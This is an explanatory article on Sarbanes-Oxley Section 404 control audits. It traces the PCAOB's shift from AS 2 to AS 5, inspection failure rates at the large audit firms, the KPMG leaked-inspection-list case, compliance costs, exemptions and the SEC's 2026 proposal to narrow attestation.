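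This argument is weaker for automated controls, because software doesn't become complacent. The PCAOB accepted that AS 2 did not rule out benchmarking them, but it did not explain in the standard how to do it.

Finally, the auditor had to evaluate how managers had assessed the controls, and to give one opinion on their assessment and another on the controls themselves. If managers correctly reported a material weakness, the auditor would give a clean opinion on their assessment and an adverse opinion on the controls. FindLaw's *Proposed PCAOB Accounting Standard No. 2*, a summary for business lawyers, noted that other combinations were possible.

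The draft required only one opinion, and several auditors suggested that it should always be about the controls. Others read the Act as requiring two opinions, because Section 404 mentions management's assessment and Section 103 mentions the controls. The PCAOB chose two opinions to balance these views.

### Why did auditors test more than they had to?

AS 2 was demanding, but it did not require auditors to test every control. They could skip a control that duplicated one they had already tested. For routine matters such as depreciation, they could rely on other people's tests to a large extent, "perhaps entirely."

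Managers complained about wasting time and money on tests of petty cash and the company coffee budget, according to Treasury & Risk's *SEC Approves PCAOB Auditing Standard 5* (2007).

Some auditors read the phrase "more than remote" too strictly when grading control flaws. AS 2 also used the phrase to define a significant account, so the same misreading would have brought more accounts into the audit. There were also concerns that auditors were looking for control flaws at a lower level of materiality than they used for the financial statements. AS 2 may have encouraged this by stating that materiality for a single account is necessarily lower than for the financial statements as a whole.

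Auditors also had good reasons to be cautious. Arthur Andersen, which had audited both Enron and WorldCom, had stopped auditing public companies in 2002. Accounting firms, which had reviewed each other's work, now faced an independent inspector with the power to punish them. Clients usually paid for the extra hours when auditors tested unnecessary controls, but a firm that skipped a control that later failed might have to defend that choice to an inspector or a court.

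The style of the standard probably added to this caution. An expert panel had advised in 2000 that auditing standards should contain "clear, concise and definitive imperatives," and the PCAOB followed that advice. An inspector can check more easily whether an auditor performed a required walkthrough than whether the auditor was right to think one unnecessary. Ramos and West also told auditors to be ready to justify any departure from the published answers of PCAOB and SEC staff, although those answers were not official rules.

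This way of reading standards was still common in 2006, when the PCAOB tried to tell auditors to do less. Its draft of AS 5 said that auditors should test "only those controls that are important" to their conclusion. Commenters objected that testing even one control that later proved unimportant would break the rules. The PCAOB had not meant that, but it removed the sentence and agreed that a standard should not set a maximum amount of work.

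### Why did managers copy their auditors?

In 2003 the SEC had let managers choose how to assess controls and had given them little practical advice. AS 2 was much more specific. It required auditors to check whether managers had decided which controls and locations to test, evaluated both the design and the operation of those controls, and graded the flaws they found. It also listed what managers' documents should contain, including how the company initiated, authorized and recorded its significant transactions.

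Managers who ignored this list took a risk, because AS 2 treated inadequate documentation as a control deficiency that could be a material weakness. If the auditor found management's process inadequate, the company could not get a clean report. The PCAOB later responded to concerns that AS 2 had become "de facto guidance" for managers, and the CFO poll suggests that some managers had used it that way.

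An auditor's caution could therefore make a company pay for two sets of tests. Suppose Calder's auditor had decided in 2005 to include its small showroom in the audit. Calder's managers would probably have documented and tested the showroom's controls as well, to avoid an argument about whether their own assessment was complete. Investors would have learned little from either set of tests, because the showroom had only $1 million of sales.

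### From guidance to a new standard

The SEC and the PCAOB held a public roundtable in April 2005, a few months after the first control audits. On May 16, the PCAOB issued guidance that stressed risk assessment, but it did not change the text of AS 2.

The guidance seems to have had a limited effect. Treasury & Risk estimated that perhaps 10% of the large companies covered by the rules had gone ahead with a risk-based approach before AS 5. It reported that many outside auditors had refused to depart from strict practice, though the PCAOB had hinted that they could. An auditor could reasonably doubt that citing a general statement about risk would be a good defense for skipping a walkthrough the standard still required.

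After a second roundtable in May 2006, the PCAOB decided to amend the standard itself. It also planned to use its inspections to encourage efficiency, and to help auditors of smaller companies, which then expected to need control audits soon. PCAOB chairman Mark Olson said in *Board to Consider Proposing a Revised Auditing Standard on Internal Control* (2006) that the costs were "not adequately aligned with the benefits."

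The SEC proposed guidance for managers on December 13, 2006, and the PCAOB proposed its new audit standard six days later, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *SEC and PCAOB Propose SOX 404 Relief Measures, Extend Compliance Dates*. The PCAOB received 175 comment letters, a large majority of which generally supported its approach. In April 2007, the SEC asked its staff to focus on making the two documents consistent, adapting the audit to smaller companies, and giving auditors more room for judgment about risk and about other people's work.

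The PCAOB adopted AS 5 in May 2007, and the SEC (2007) approved it unanimously on July 25. It became compulsory for fiscal years ending on or after November 15, 2007. The main changes to the scope of the audit were:

| | AS 2 (2004) | AS 5 (2007) |
|---|---|---|
| **Locations** | Emphasis on covering enough of the business | Emphasis on risk |
| **Choice of accounts** | Size could make a low-risk account significant | Same risk factors as in the audit of the accounts |
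| **Walkthroughs** | At least one for each major class of transactions, by the auditor personally | Auditor must meet four objectives, often through a walkthrough, and may supervise others who help |
| **Other people's tests** | Auditor's own work must be the principal evidence | Depends on the risk and on the testers' competence and objectivity |
| **Earlier years' results** | Each audit must stand on its own | Can reduce testing, but auditors still may not rotate tests between years |
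| **Management's process** | Auditor evaluates it and gives an opinion on management's assessment | Auditor gives an opinion only on the controls |

The rule on walkthroughs changed twice. The 2006 proposal required one for each significant process, a broader category than a class of transactions, so auditors would have needed fewer. Some companies and auditors said this would save work, but others said auditors were already doing walkthroughs at that level. The PCAOB then decided that the requirement had sometimes distracted auditors from its purpose, and that some had completed walkthroughs without achieving it. The final standard therefore describes what the auditor needs to understand, including where in a process misstatements could arise.

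AS 5 removed some work but also gave fraud more emphasis. Commenters had complained that the draft left fraud until near the end, so the PCAOB moved the discussion of it to the section on planning. The final standard also identifies fraud by managers as a higher-risk area that deserves more of the auditor's attention.

### What did the SEC tell managers?

The SEC's 2007 guidance gave managers their own method for assessing controls. They first identify how the accounts could be materially wrong and which controls address those risks. They then decide how much evidence they need about each control, based on how likely the account is to be misstated and how likely the control is to fail. A complicated estimate that depends on one person's judgment needs much more evidence than a simple automated calculation. Managers may use another method, but an assessment that follows the guidance satisfies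 the SEC's rules.

Managers and auditors can rely on different evidence. Managers see their controls in use every day, and the PCAOB accepted that this could affect how much more evidence managers needed. For example, Calder's controller works beside the payroll staff and might see them compare the payroll with staff lists every month. The auditor visits only occasionally, so he or she has to inspect the records or repeat the comparison.

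The freedom to use less formal evidence would have been of little use to managers under AS 2, because the auditor could have judged their evaluation process inadequate. AS 5 removed the auditor's evaluation of that process, so managers no longer need the auditor to approve their method.

### Did AS 5 cut too far?

In 2007, several commenters told the PCAOB that auditors had often failed to apply a risk-based approach properly when auditing accounts, so a control audit that depended on the same skill might miss important problems. An auditor who wrongly judges an area to be low-risk will do little testing there and may never discover the mistake. A fixed rule wastes work on low-risk areas, but it also makes the auditor check areas that were wrongly judged to be low-risk.

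The PCAOB replied that the first audits under AS 2 had shown the opposite danger. Auditors who paid too little attention to risk could overlook the areas most likely to cause a material misstatement among the many others. The PCAOB gave no figures for how often this had happened.

The PCAOB also accepted that its risk assessment standards might need improvement, and made reviewing them a priority. According to the PCAOB text of AS 5, the resulting amendments applied to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2010. Auditors of a company with a December year-end therefore completed four audits under AS 5, for 2007 through 2010, before the new risk standards took effect.

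Commenters also objected to the shortcuts that AS 5 encouraged. Some doubted that many company-wide controls were precise enough to replace detailed tests. Others pointed out that features of small companies that the PCAOB saw as reasons to simplify the audit might instead call for more testing. For example, a chief executive who is closely involved in daily business may notice errors quickly, but can also override the controls more easily. AS 5 warns that such overrides may be a particular concern at smaller companies.

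It is hard to tell how much AS 5 itself changed costs or the detection of weaknesses. Fees could have fallen without it, because companies had already done most of their initial documentation and the PCAOB had expected auditors to get faster with repetition. The SEC also issued its guidance for managers in the same year, and a recession began in December 2007.

A fair test would need a comparison group. Researchers could compare companies whose fiscal years ended shortly before November 15, 2007, with those whose years ended shortly after. But auditors could adopt AS 5 early once the SEC approved it in July, so some companies in the first group may have been audited under the new standard. Researchers could also use companies exempt from control audits to estimate how ordinary audit fees were changing, but those companies are much smaller and may have responded differently to the recession.

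A fall in the number of reported material weaknesses would also be ambiguous, because companies might have repaired their controls, auditors might have stopped exaggerating minor flaws, or auditors might have started to miss serious ones. Telling these apart requires examining the auditors' files to see whether the evidence supported their opinions. PCAOB inspectors did this in the following years and found many control audits in which the evidence did not support the auditor's opinion.

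## Who checks the control auditors, and what do they find?

An accounting firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a US public company, but registration alone shows little about a firm's work. According to Accounting Today's *SEC approves PCAOB rule change on deregistering firms*, registered firms must file annual reports and pay annual fees, and the PCAOB can remove a firm that does neither for two years. Accounting Today also reported that 60% of registered firms performed no audits of the kinds the PCAOB oversees, citing the PCAOB's 2025 annual report.

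PCAOB inspections are a more serious check. The board inspects firms with more than 100 public company clients every year, and other firms with such clients at least once every three years. Inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, read parts of the files and question the audit teams. The firm then has 30 days to contest a draft of the report. It can also ask the SEC to review the final findings before publication, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (2026), by former PCAOB lawyer George Kramer.

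The published report describes each failed audit without naming the company. It omits criticisms of the firm's quality control, which the PCAOB publishes only if the firm does not address them within 12 months.

The PCAOB can also fine firms and individual auditors, bar them from public company audits or revoke a firm's registration. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act keeps these proceedings confidential until they end. Investors may therefore rely for years on an auditor who is facing charges.

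Most of the PCAOB's money comes from compulsory fees on public companies, based on their market value, and on brokers and dealers. The companies can't choose their inspector.

### What inspectors found

In December 2012, the PCAOB reported on its 2010 inspections of the eight largest US audit firms. In 46 of 309 control audits (15%), the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion on the controls. In 39 of those 46, it also lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts. The share of control audits without enough evidence for the opinion on controls rose to 22% in the 2011 inspections. The PCAOB listed heavy workloads, poor training and misuse of AS 5's top-down approach among the likely causes.

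In October 2013, PCAOB staff issued a practice alert explaining how to apply the existing standard in the areas where auditors kept failing. It covered choosing controls to test, managers' reviews, computer-generated reports, roll-forward and using other people's work. PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) still listed control audits among the recurring problems for 2022 to 2024.

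The PCAOB's headline measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts, the controls or both. For all firms together, it fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement* (2025). The latest rates for the six largest firms come from Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results for 2025*:

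| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| **Big Four combined** | **26%** | **20%** | **8%** |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

In the 2025 inspections, 20 Big Four audits failed, and 16 of them had flaws in the control audit. Inspectors reviewed 227 Big Four control audits, so 7% of the control audits failed.

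### Why the rates do not describe all audits

The PCAOB mostly inspects audits that it considers risky. At each Big Four firm in 2025, it chose 48 audits for their risk and 12 at random, and a special team chose another four to study particular topics. The four firms' inspection reports show how much the method of selection matters:

| Big Four audits that failed | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
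| **Chosen for risk** | 47 of 171 (27%) | 45 of 192 (23%) | 19 of 192 (10%) |
| **Chosen at random or by the special team** | 12 of 59 (20%) | 5 of 63 (8%) | 1 of 64 (2%) |

The failure rate for an average Big Four audit is therefore probably lower than the headline figure. But inspectors read only part of each file, usually the hardest part, so the figure excludes any failures elsewhere.

A failed audit also doesn't mean the company's controls were bad. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) explains that inspectors have only the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures, with no direct access to the company's managers or books. They can usually tell that an opinion lacked support, but not whether it was wrong.

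### Testing a manager's review

In nine of the 16 flawed control audits, the auditor tested no control for at least one important risk. In seven, the auditor tested someone's review of figures, access rights or software changes without finding out what the reviewer did. Weak testing of reviews has been a common failing since the 2012 report.

At Calder, the fictional tool maker, the controller reviews the estimate of unpaid rebates each January. A signed copy of the estimate shows only that the controller signed it. The auditor also needs to know what the controller compared the estimate with, how large a gap would have prompted questions, which figures the controller questioned, and whether the sales report behind the estimate was complete.

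EY failed to properly test a very similar control. One of its clients owed customers sales incentives and estimated the amount from a budget for each customer. In its report on EY, the PCAOB (2026) found that the auditors had identified a fraud risk in this area but had not examined how the client's reviewers decided that the budgets were reasonable. The auditors also had not tested any controls over some of the data the reviewers used.

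A weak test of one review can undermine other tests. At one KPMG client, the auditors did not establish how a reviewer checked that software changes had been properly tested and approved. The PCAOB also found that their test of an automated control over purchases, which relied on the same software, was insufficient.

The top-down approach makes this problem hard to avoid because it encourages auditors to test one precise review instead of many small controls. Relying on such reviews saves auditors the most work, but these reviews are also the hardest controls to test because much of a review happens in the reviewer's head.

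### Independence, and who pays

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars auditors from keeping a client's books, designing its financial information systems, running its internal audit or acting as its management. So Calder's auditor could not have built the new rebate software or designed its approval process and then judged whether they worked. The auditor may recommend improvements, but managers must make the decisions. The audit committee must approve any permitted extra services in advance, and the lead audit partner must change every five years.

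Firms do break the independence rules. According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026), PwC told inspectors about 132 possible breaches in a 12-month period, involving 71 public companies. Most concerned financial relationships, such as investments in clients, but six concerned banned services by foreign affiliates, such as performing management functions. KPMG reported 19. The PCAOB warns against comparing these numbers, because a firm that monitors itself more closely may find more breaches.

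Under the rules, the company still pays its auditor, which is the main conflict of interest. The audit committee hires the auditor and sets the fee, so the executives whose controls the auditor judges do not formally decide. But an auditor who annoys a client can still lose it, and other companies may notice. Elizabeth Cowle and Stephen Rowe found in *Don't Make Me Look Bad* (2022) that audit offices that reported more material weaknesses went on to grow more slowly than others.

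In 2011, the PCAOB considered requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, so that auditors would have less to lose from upsetting a client. Companies and audit firms objected to the cost and the loss of experience, the House voted in 2013 to forbid such a requirement, and the PCAOB dropped the idea. Congress funded the PCAOB through a compulsory levy and could have funded audits the same way, but it left companies to choose and pay their own auditors.

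Audit firms also have a financial interest in keeping control audits compulsory. They stand to lose more than $400 million in fees if the SEC relaxes its audit rules as planned, according to *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. So the firms' support for the requirement is weak evidence of its value to investors.

### The leaked inspection lists

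KPMG did badly in PCAOB inspections in the early 2010s, and its leaders made better results a priority. From 2015, the firm hired former PCAOB staff, and senior partners obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Someone still working at the PCAOB supplied some of this information.

The partners used the lists to have audit files reviewed and revised after KPMG had issued its opinions. Auditors at the time had 45 days after issuing a report to finish assembling the file, and the PCAOB has since cut that to 14 days.

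In early 2017, a KPMG partner learned of a new list and reported it, and the firm told the regulators. KPMG dismissed five partners, including the head of its audit practice, and one other employee. In 2019 it admitted the facts and paid the SEC a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its auditors on internal training exams.

The scheme could work only if KPMG was the only firm that knew which audits inspectors had chosen. If every firm knew, they could take extra care over those audits and neglect the rest, and inspectors would learn little about ordinary audits.

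### Do inspections reward paperwork?

Auditors have long complained that inspectors judge the documentation more than the audit itself. An auditor who questioned Calder's controller closely but took poor notes might do worse in an inspection than one who did less and documented it well. The KPMG case gives this complaint some support, since the partners evidently thought revising old files would improve their inspection results. The revisions came too late to help investors who had already relied on the audit opinions.

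The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* says that of 312 audits inspected in 2025, only one led to a restatement. That number matches the total for the six largest firms. The PwC report describes one client's restatement as unrelated to the inspection, so inspectors may not have prompted even that one. But restatements are a poor test of control audits, because a company can have a material weakness without any error in its accounts.

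Changes to the control opinions are a better test. After the 2023 inspections, two EY clients and one PwC client revised their reports on controls, and the auditors changed their opinions to adverse. After the 2024 inspections, EY reissued two control reports to add material weaknesses. These cases are few compared with the roughly 200 Big Four control audits that inspectors reviewed in 2023. But in each one, investors had received a report that missed a serious problem, an error that better audit documentation would not have fixed.

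The headline rate also excludes most purely formal errors, which the PCAOB lists separately. In the 2025 inspections, for example, the PCAOB found that EY had wrongly told six audit committees there were no significant deficiencies, which a control audit cannot establish.

Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017) that when inspectors identified more flaws in a firm's control audits, the firm later issued more adverse control opinions, including to clients whose accounts were misstated. The firm's fees also rose. Better paperwork alone might explain the higher fees, but it would not obviously explain why auditors caught more bad controls.

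### The PCAOB at the end of 2026

In 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The Senate removed that provision, but the SEC has since replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget.

The SEC forced out the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, in July 2025. Her permanent successor, Demetrios Logothetis, a former EY partner, took office in early 2026. Law360's *SEC Approves Cuts To PCAOB Budget, Board Member Salaries* reported a 9.4% cut in the PCAOB's 2026 budget. Umesh's *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (2026) reported that the board had approved $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent. In August, Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026) reported that the PCAOB also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

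The PCAOB also brought fewer disciplinary actions in 2025, 37 compared with 51 the year before, and penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The PCAOB had finalized most of the 2025 cases before Williams left.

These changes have made the good 2025 inspection results harder to interpret. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for its drop from 28% to 5%. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog article, Kramer calculates that the odds of the Big Four's overall improvement arising by chance are about 1 in 14,000, and suspects that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings. The four firms' reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, which might mean some firms had contested their drafts. Kramer admits that this is speculation, and the process is secret.

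Failures became much rarer both among audits chosen for risk and among the others, so the PCAOB can't have produced the whole improvement by choosing easier audits. But better auditing and more lenient inspection would both have this effect. Comparing the draft reports with the published ones would help distinguish between these explanations, and Kramer suggests that audit committees ask their auditors for the differences.

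The PCAOB's new quality-control standard, QC 1000, takes effect on December 15, 2026. It replaces rules the accounting profession wrote for itself decades ago. Each firm that performs audits under PCAOB standards must identify what could go wrong with the quality of its work, set up controls against those risks, and evaluate the system every year. The firm must report the result to the PCAOB, but the report will not be public. The yearly evaluation is similar to the assessment of internal controls that Section 404(a) requires of the firms' clients.

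As adopted in 2024, the standard also required the largest firms to have an outsider evaluate their quality control. In June 2026, the PCAOB proposed dropping this requirement, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. It dropped the requirement in September. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism over implementation burden* quotes one speaker at the board's meeting, who said the release did not make "an obvious case for rescission", especially for firms with more than 500 public company clients. *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that the SEC approved the changes on November 2.

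The PCAOB may now shift its inspections toward firms' quality-control systems, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB finalizes simplified quality control amendments*. The shift could uncover problems, such as poor training, that affect hundreds of audits. But if inspectors open fewer individual files, they will have less evidence of whether a firm's system works in practice, and the public may lose the failure rates that now allow some comparison between firms.

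## What do control audits cost, and which companies are excused?

When the SEC wrote its rules for Section 404 in 2003, it estimated they would cost the average company about $91,000 a year. That figure left out the auditor's fee for attestation, which many commenters had warned could be substantial. In March 2005, as the first control audits were finishing, Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, surveyed 217 companies with average revenue of $5 billion. Their first year of compliance had cost an average of $4.36 million: $1.34 million for internal work, $1.72 million for consultants, software and other outside help, and $1.30 million in extra fees to the auditor.

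The average cost in the survey was almost 50 times the SEC's forecast, but the forecast covered every company that would have to comply, and most of them were much smaller than those surveyed. The finance chiefs also had an interest in showing that the law was expensive. Even so, the surveyed companies spent about $3 million each before paying the auditor, and size alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

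The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal to exempt many more companies, cites a lower figure from a later staff survey. Public companies in general reported first-year attestation costs of $759,000, including staff time and outside vendors. First-year costs also include one-time work, such as documenting controls. SEC staff found in 2011 that costs had fallen significantly after AS 5 replaced AS 2.

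### Why small companies feel it more

Companies pay for staff, technology and travel to run and test their controls, and then pay the auditor. In a 2013 study that GAO analyzed, the auditor's fee came to almost half the total for companies that needed attestation.

Internal compliance costs rise with company size, but much more slowly than revenue. In 2023, the consulting firm Protiviti surveyed more than 500 people at companies subject to the Act. Companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million on internal compliance, and those with more than $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. At those rates, Calder, the invented tool maker, would spend about 0.1% of its $1 billion revenue, while a company with $20 billion would spend less than 0.01%.

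Some of the work is much the same at any company, such as documenting how the accounts get from the ledger to the annual report. Large companies can also afford better control systems, which may reduce the testing their auditors have to do.

People disagree about whether costs are still rising. Protiviti's surveys show internal costs roughly flat from 2016 to 2023, partly because companies moved work to cheaper countries. But one audit committee member told GAO that the auditor's hours on control testing had risen from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and the audit fee from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB's demands. PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007 and that they had applied it consistently in inspections.

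### What does attestation add to the audit fee?

Companies disclose their total audit fee but not how much of it pays for attestation. Many of the auditor's hours serve both the control audit and the financial statement audit. If Calder's auditor checks 25 rebate approvals, the results support the opinion on controls and also help determine how much of the rebate expense to check. Any split of those hours between the two audits would be somewhat arbitrary.

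GAO therefore looked at how the total audit fee changed when a company lost its exemption. It found 539 companies that first became subject to attestation between 2020 and 2022 and had not obtained it voluntarily before. From a random sample of 102, it found fee data for 98. Their fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year the exemption ended. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, possibly because some companies paid for a trial run, and rose by another $47,000 the year after.

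GAO also ran a regression on the 2019 through 2023 fees of the 96 companies that had revenue. After adjusting for revenue and year, it found that audit costs were 19% higher for non-exempt companies than for exempt ones. All 96 companies changed status, so the 19% mainly reflects how costs differed within the same companies before and after they lost the exemption.

This design may overstate the cost of attestation, because companies often lose the exemption by growing, and growth can complicate an audit in ways that revenue does not capture. If a company bought a foreign competitor in the same year, for example, the estimate might include some of the extra audit work caused by the purchase. But trial runs raise fees in the last exempt year, which makes the later increase look smaller. GAO calls its result an approximation at best and says that the sample does not represent all public companies.

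The SEC also cites its own estimates from 2019 and those in studies by Susan Chaplinsky and colleagues (2017), Weili Ge and colleagues (2017), and Craig Lewis and Joshua White (2023).

| Estimate | Companies | What it counts | Cost per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 98 that lost their exemption | Rise in audit fee that year | $219,000 (median) |
| SEC, 2019 | Smaller companies it planned to exempt | All costs of attestation | $210,000 a year |
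| Chaplinsky and colleagues | Newly public companies | Audit fee | About $100,000 a year |
| Ge and colleagues | Market value below $300 million | Audit fee | $73,165 a year |
| Lewis and White | Four to seven biotech companies | Audit fee, consultants and staff time | About $800,000 a year |

For smaller companies, attestation probably adds about $70,000 to $220,000 to the audit fee. The total cost is higher and much less certain, because estimates rely on what companies report about the cost of their own staff and consultants. One biotech company that wanted to keep its exemption told GAO it expected attestation to double its $500,000 audit fee and add $400,000 in internal costs.

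### Either side of $75 million

The SEC originally applied Section 404 only to companies with a public float of at least $75 million, and repeatedly postponed it for the rest. Companies with floats of $70 million and $80 million are much alike, but only the larger ones had to comply in 2004. Peter Iliev used this cutoff in *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) to compare companies on either side of it.

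Audit costs rose substantially more at the companies that had to comply, and their shares did worse. These companies also reported earnings more conservatively, which some investors would count as a benefit. Iliev concluded that compliance, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies.

This comparison is better evidence than a survey because the exempt companies show what would probably have happened to fees and share prices anyway. But the smaller companies were excused from both management's assessment and attestation, so the comparison measures the combined cost. It also dates from the years of AS 2, when auditors did more work than necessary. And it applies to companies near $75 million, so it provides little evidence about companies ten or twenty times as large.

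Ivy Zhang (2007) studied how share prices reacted when the SEC announced a delay to Section 404, comparing companies that got longer and shorter delays because their fiscal years ended at different times. Among companies below the $75 million line, whose median market value was $22 million, those with the longer delay gained 1.3% more. Among larger companies, with a median of $509 million, the difference was not statistically significant. Investors seem to have considered the requirement a real burden on tiny companies, but it is unclear whether they thought the same about medium-sized ones.

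### Does the requirement keep companies small or private?

Critics also blame Section 404 for indirect costs. They say it makes companies stay small, leave the stock market or never join it, and spend less on research.

The best evidence concerns companies staying small to avoid the audit. If they do this, unusually many should be just below the threshold and unusually few just above it. Iliev found this pattern around $75 million, as did Feng Gao and colleagues (2009). The pattern is hard to explain except as avoidance, but companies above the threshold also had to file their reports sooner, so they may have been avoiding the earlier deadline as well as the audit.

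The effect may not have lasted. Dhammika Dharmapala (2022) found that companies clustered below $75 million from 2003 to 2009 but hardly at all from 2010 to 2015. Congress made the exemption permanent in 2010, which should have given companies more reason to stay below the line. The clustering plausibly faded because control audits had become cheaper. However, Michael Ewens and colleagues (2024), using data from 1992 to 2018, found that companies clustered at three regulatory thresholds, mainly by borrowing instead of issuing shares.

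Ewens and colleagues then used the clustering to estimate what regulation costs a public company. They concluded that these costs affect companies' decisions to go public more than their decisions to leave the public markets. They also found that the costs explain only a small part of the fall in the number of public companies, which peaked in 1996, eight years before the first control audits. Other researchers attribute the decline to mergers, the growing supply of private capital, and falling profits at small companies.

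Some evidence suggests that Section 404 reduces research and investment. Huasheng Gao and Jin Zhang (2019) found that companies subject to it produced fewer patents and received fewer patent citations relative to companies that were not. This comparison is more persuasive than a fall in patents after 2004 alone would be, but patents are an imperfect measure of research. Michael Dambra and Matthew Gustafson (2021) found that newly public companies invested more after Congress relaxed the rules for them in 2012. Congress relaxed several rules at once, however, so the change to attestation may have had little effect.

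The argument that Section 404 drove companies off public markets relies mostly on comparing the years before and after the Act. Ellen Engel and colleagues (2007) found that more companies went private after it passed. Christian Leuz and colleagues (2008) found a jump in companies "going dark", meaning they stopped reporting to the SEC though their shares could still trade informally. They attributed most of the jump to the Act, but many of these companies were also in distress or had poor prospects. The Act also changed much more than control audits, so even a correct finding about the whole Act would not show how much Section 404(b) contributed.

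### Who is exempt now?

Congress and the SEC have widened the exemptions three times:

| Year | Who became exempt from attestation | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| **2010** | Companies with a float below $75 million | Congress, in the Dodd-Frank Act |
| **2012** | "Emerging growth companies", for up to five years after their first share offering | Congress, in the JOBS Act |
| **2020** | Companies with revenue below $100 million and a float below $700 million | SEC |

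The 2010 exemption covered about 60% of reporting companies at the time, though few of them had ever had a control audit, because the SEC had repeatedly postponed the requirement. Congress also asked the SEC how to reduce the burden on companies with floats between $75 million and $250 million. In 2011, SEC staff recommended keeping the audits for these companies because they had found strong evidence that the audits made financial reporting more reliable.

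An emerging growth company must now have revenue below $1.235 billion. It loses the status early if it passes that limit, issues too much debt or, in most cases, reaches a float of $700 million, so growth can end the exemption sooner than the company expected. GAO cites a study in which 17 of 40 such companies lost the status within two years of going public.

The 2020 exemption mainly helps companies such as biotech firms, which can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars while having almost nothing to sell. The SEC reasoned that these companies had little income to pay for attestation and were less likely to make some common errors, such as recording revenue too early.

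Exempt companies must still assess their own controls under Section 404(a), although a newly public company can usually wait until its second annual report. Exempt companies may also choose to pay for an auditor's attestation, but fewer than 6% did in 2024. The SEC infers that most think it isn't worth the cost. It also accepts that managers may ignore benefits to the wider market, and that their interests can differ from those of shareholders. Some managers may therefore decline an audit that investors would want.

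### The SEC's proposal of May 2026

About 2,740 companies need attestation today, a little under half of those that file annual reports on the SEC's domestic forms. In May 2026 the SEC proposed keeping the requirement only for companies that have had a float of at least $2 billion for two years running and have reported to the SEC for at least five years.

| | Today | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
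| **Companies that need attestation** | About 2,740 | 1,146 |
| **Share of all reporting companies** | 46% | 19% |
| **Share of total public float** | About 99% | 93.5% |

The proposal would exempt 1,596 companies, or 58% of those that now need a control audit. Suppose Calder has a float of $800 million, meaning that outside shareholders own that much of its stock. Calder needs a control audit now. Under the proposal, it would not need one until its float had been at least $2 billion for two years in a row.

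The SEC would also have companies measure their float using their average share price over ten trading days. They now use the price on the last business day of their second fiscal quarter, so a brief jump can trigger a year of extra work.

The change would affect some industries more than others. Of the companies that now have floats above $700 million and face the strictest reporting rules, 103 of 152 drug companies would move to the lighter regime, compared with 14 of 77 utilities. The lighter regime would also cover 87 of 153 banks, although bank law would still require attestation at those above the FDIC's threshold.

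The SEC estimates the whole package, which also shortens many other disclosures, would save companies about $1.9 billion a year. It hopes lower costs will persuade more companies to go public and stay public, giving investors more choice. Excused companies would still need an ordinary audit, and the companies that make up nearly all of the market's value would still need control audits.

The SEC justifies the $2 billion threshold by comparing it with the one it set in 2005, when it created a top tier for companies with public floats above $700 million. Those companies made up almost 95% of the market's value. Rising share prices have since pushed that figure to 98.8%, and a $2 billion threshold would lower it to 93.5%. Adjusting the $700 million threshold for inflation would raise it to only $1.15 billion, while adjusting it for the rise in the S&P 500 would raise it to $3.85 billion.

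This is a reasonable way to update the top tier, but a weak argument for limiting control audits to it. In 2005 the top tier determined how quickly a company had to file its reports, while control audits applied to every company with a float above $75 million. The SEC would be restoring an old boundary for filing deadlines and applying it to control audits, which were never limited to the top tier.

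The evidence on cost also doesn't represent the companies that would benefit very well. Of those 1,596 companies, 964 are in the present top tier, but the SEC acknowledges that GAO's sample consisted of smaller companies. It also acknowledges that larger companies probably pay more for attestation but find it less of a burden. An extra $219,000 a year is 0.3% of a $75 million float and 0.02% of a $1 billion one. Even if the larger company paid three times as much, its cost as a share of float would be less than a quarter of the smaller one's.

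### What did commenters say?

Much of the criticism concerns the five-year rule, which has no upper limit on company size. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, lists companies that now have control audits and could lose them because they have not been reporting separately for long enough. They include GE Vernova, a power equipment maker that split off from General Electric, with about 75,000 employees and a float of $144 billion, and Reddit, with a float of $21 billion.

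A company such as GE Vernova has to build some of its own systems after separating from its parent, but GE Vernova has already done so and entered the top tier. Georgiev suggests letting companies already in the tier stay there and shortening the wait for large companies that split off in future. By the SEC's figures, the five-year rule accounts for only about 90 of the companies that would fall outside the top tier, so changing it for the largest would reduce the proposed relief only slightly.

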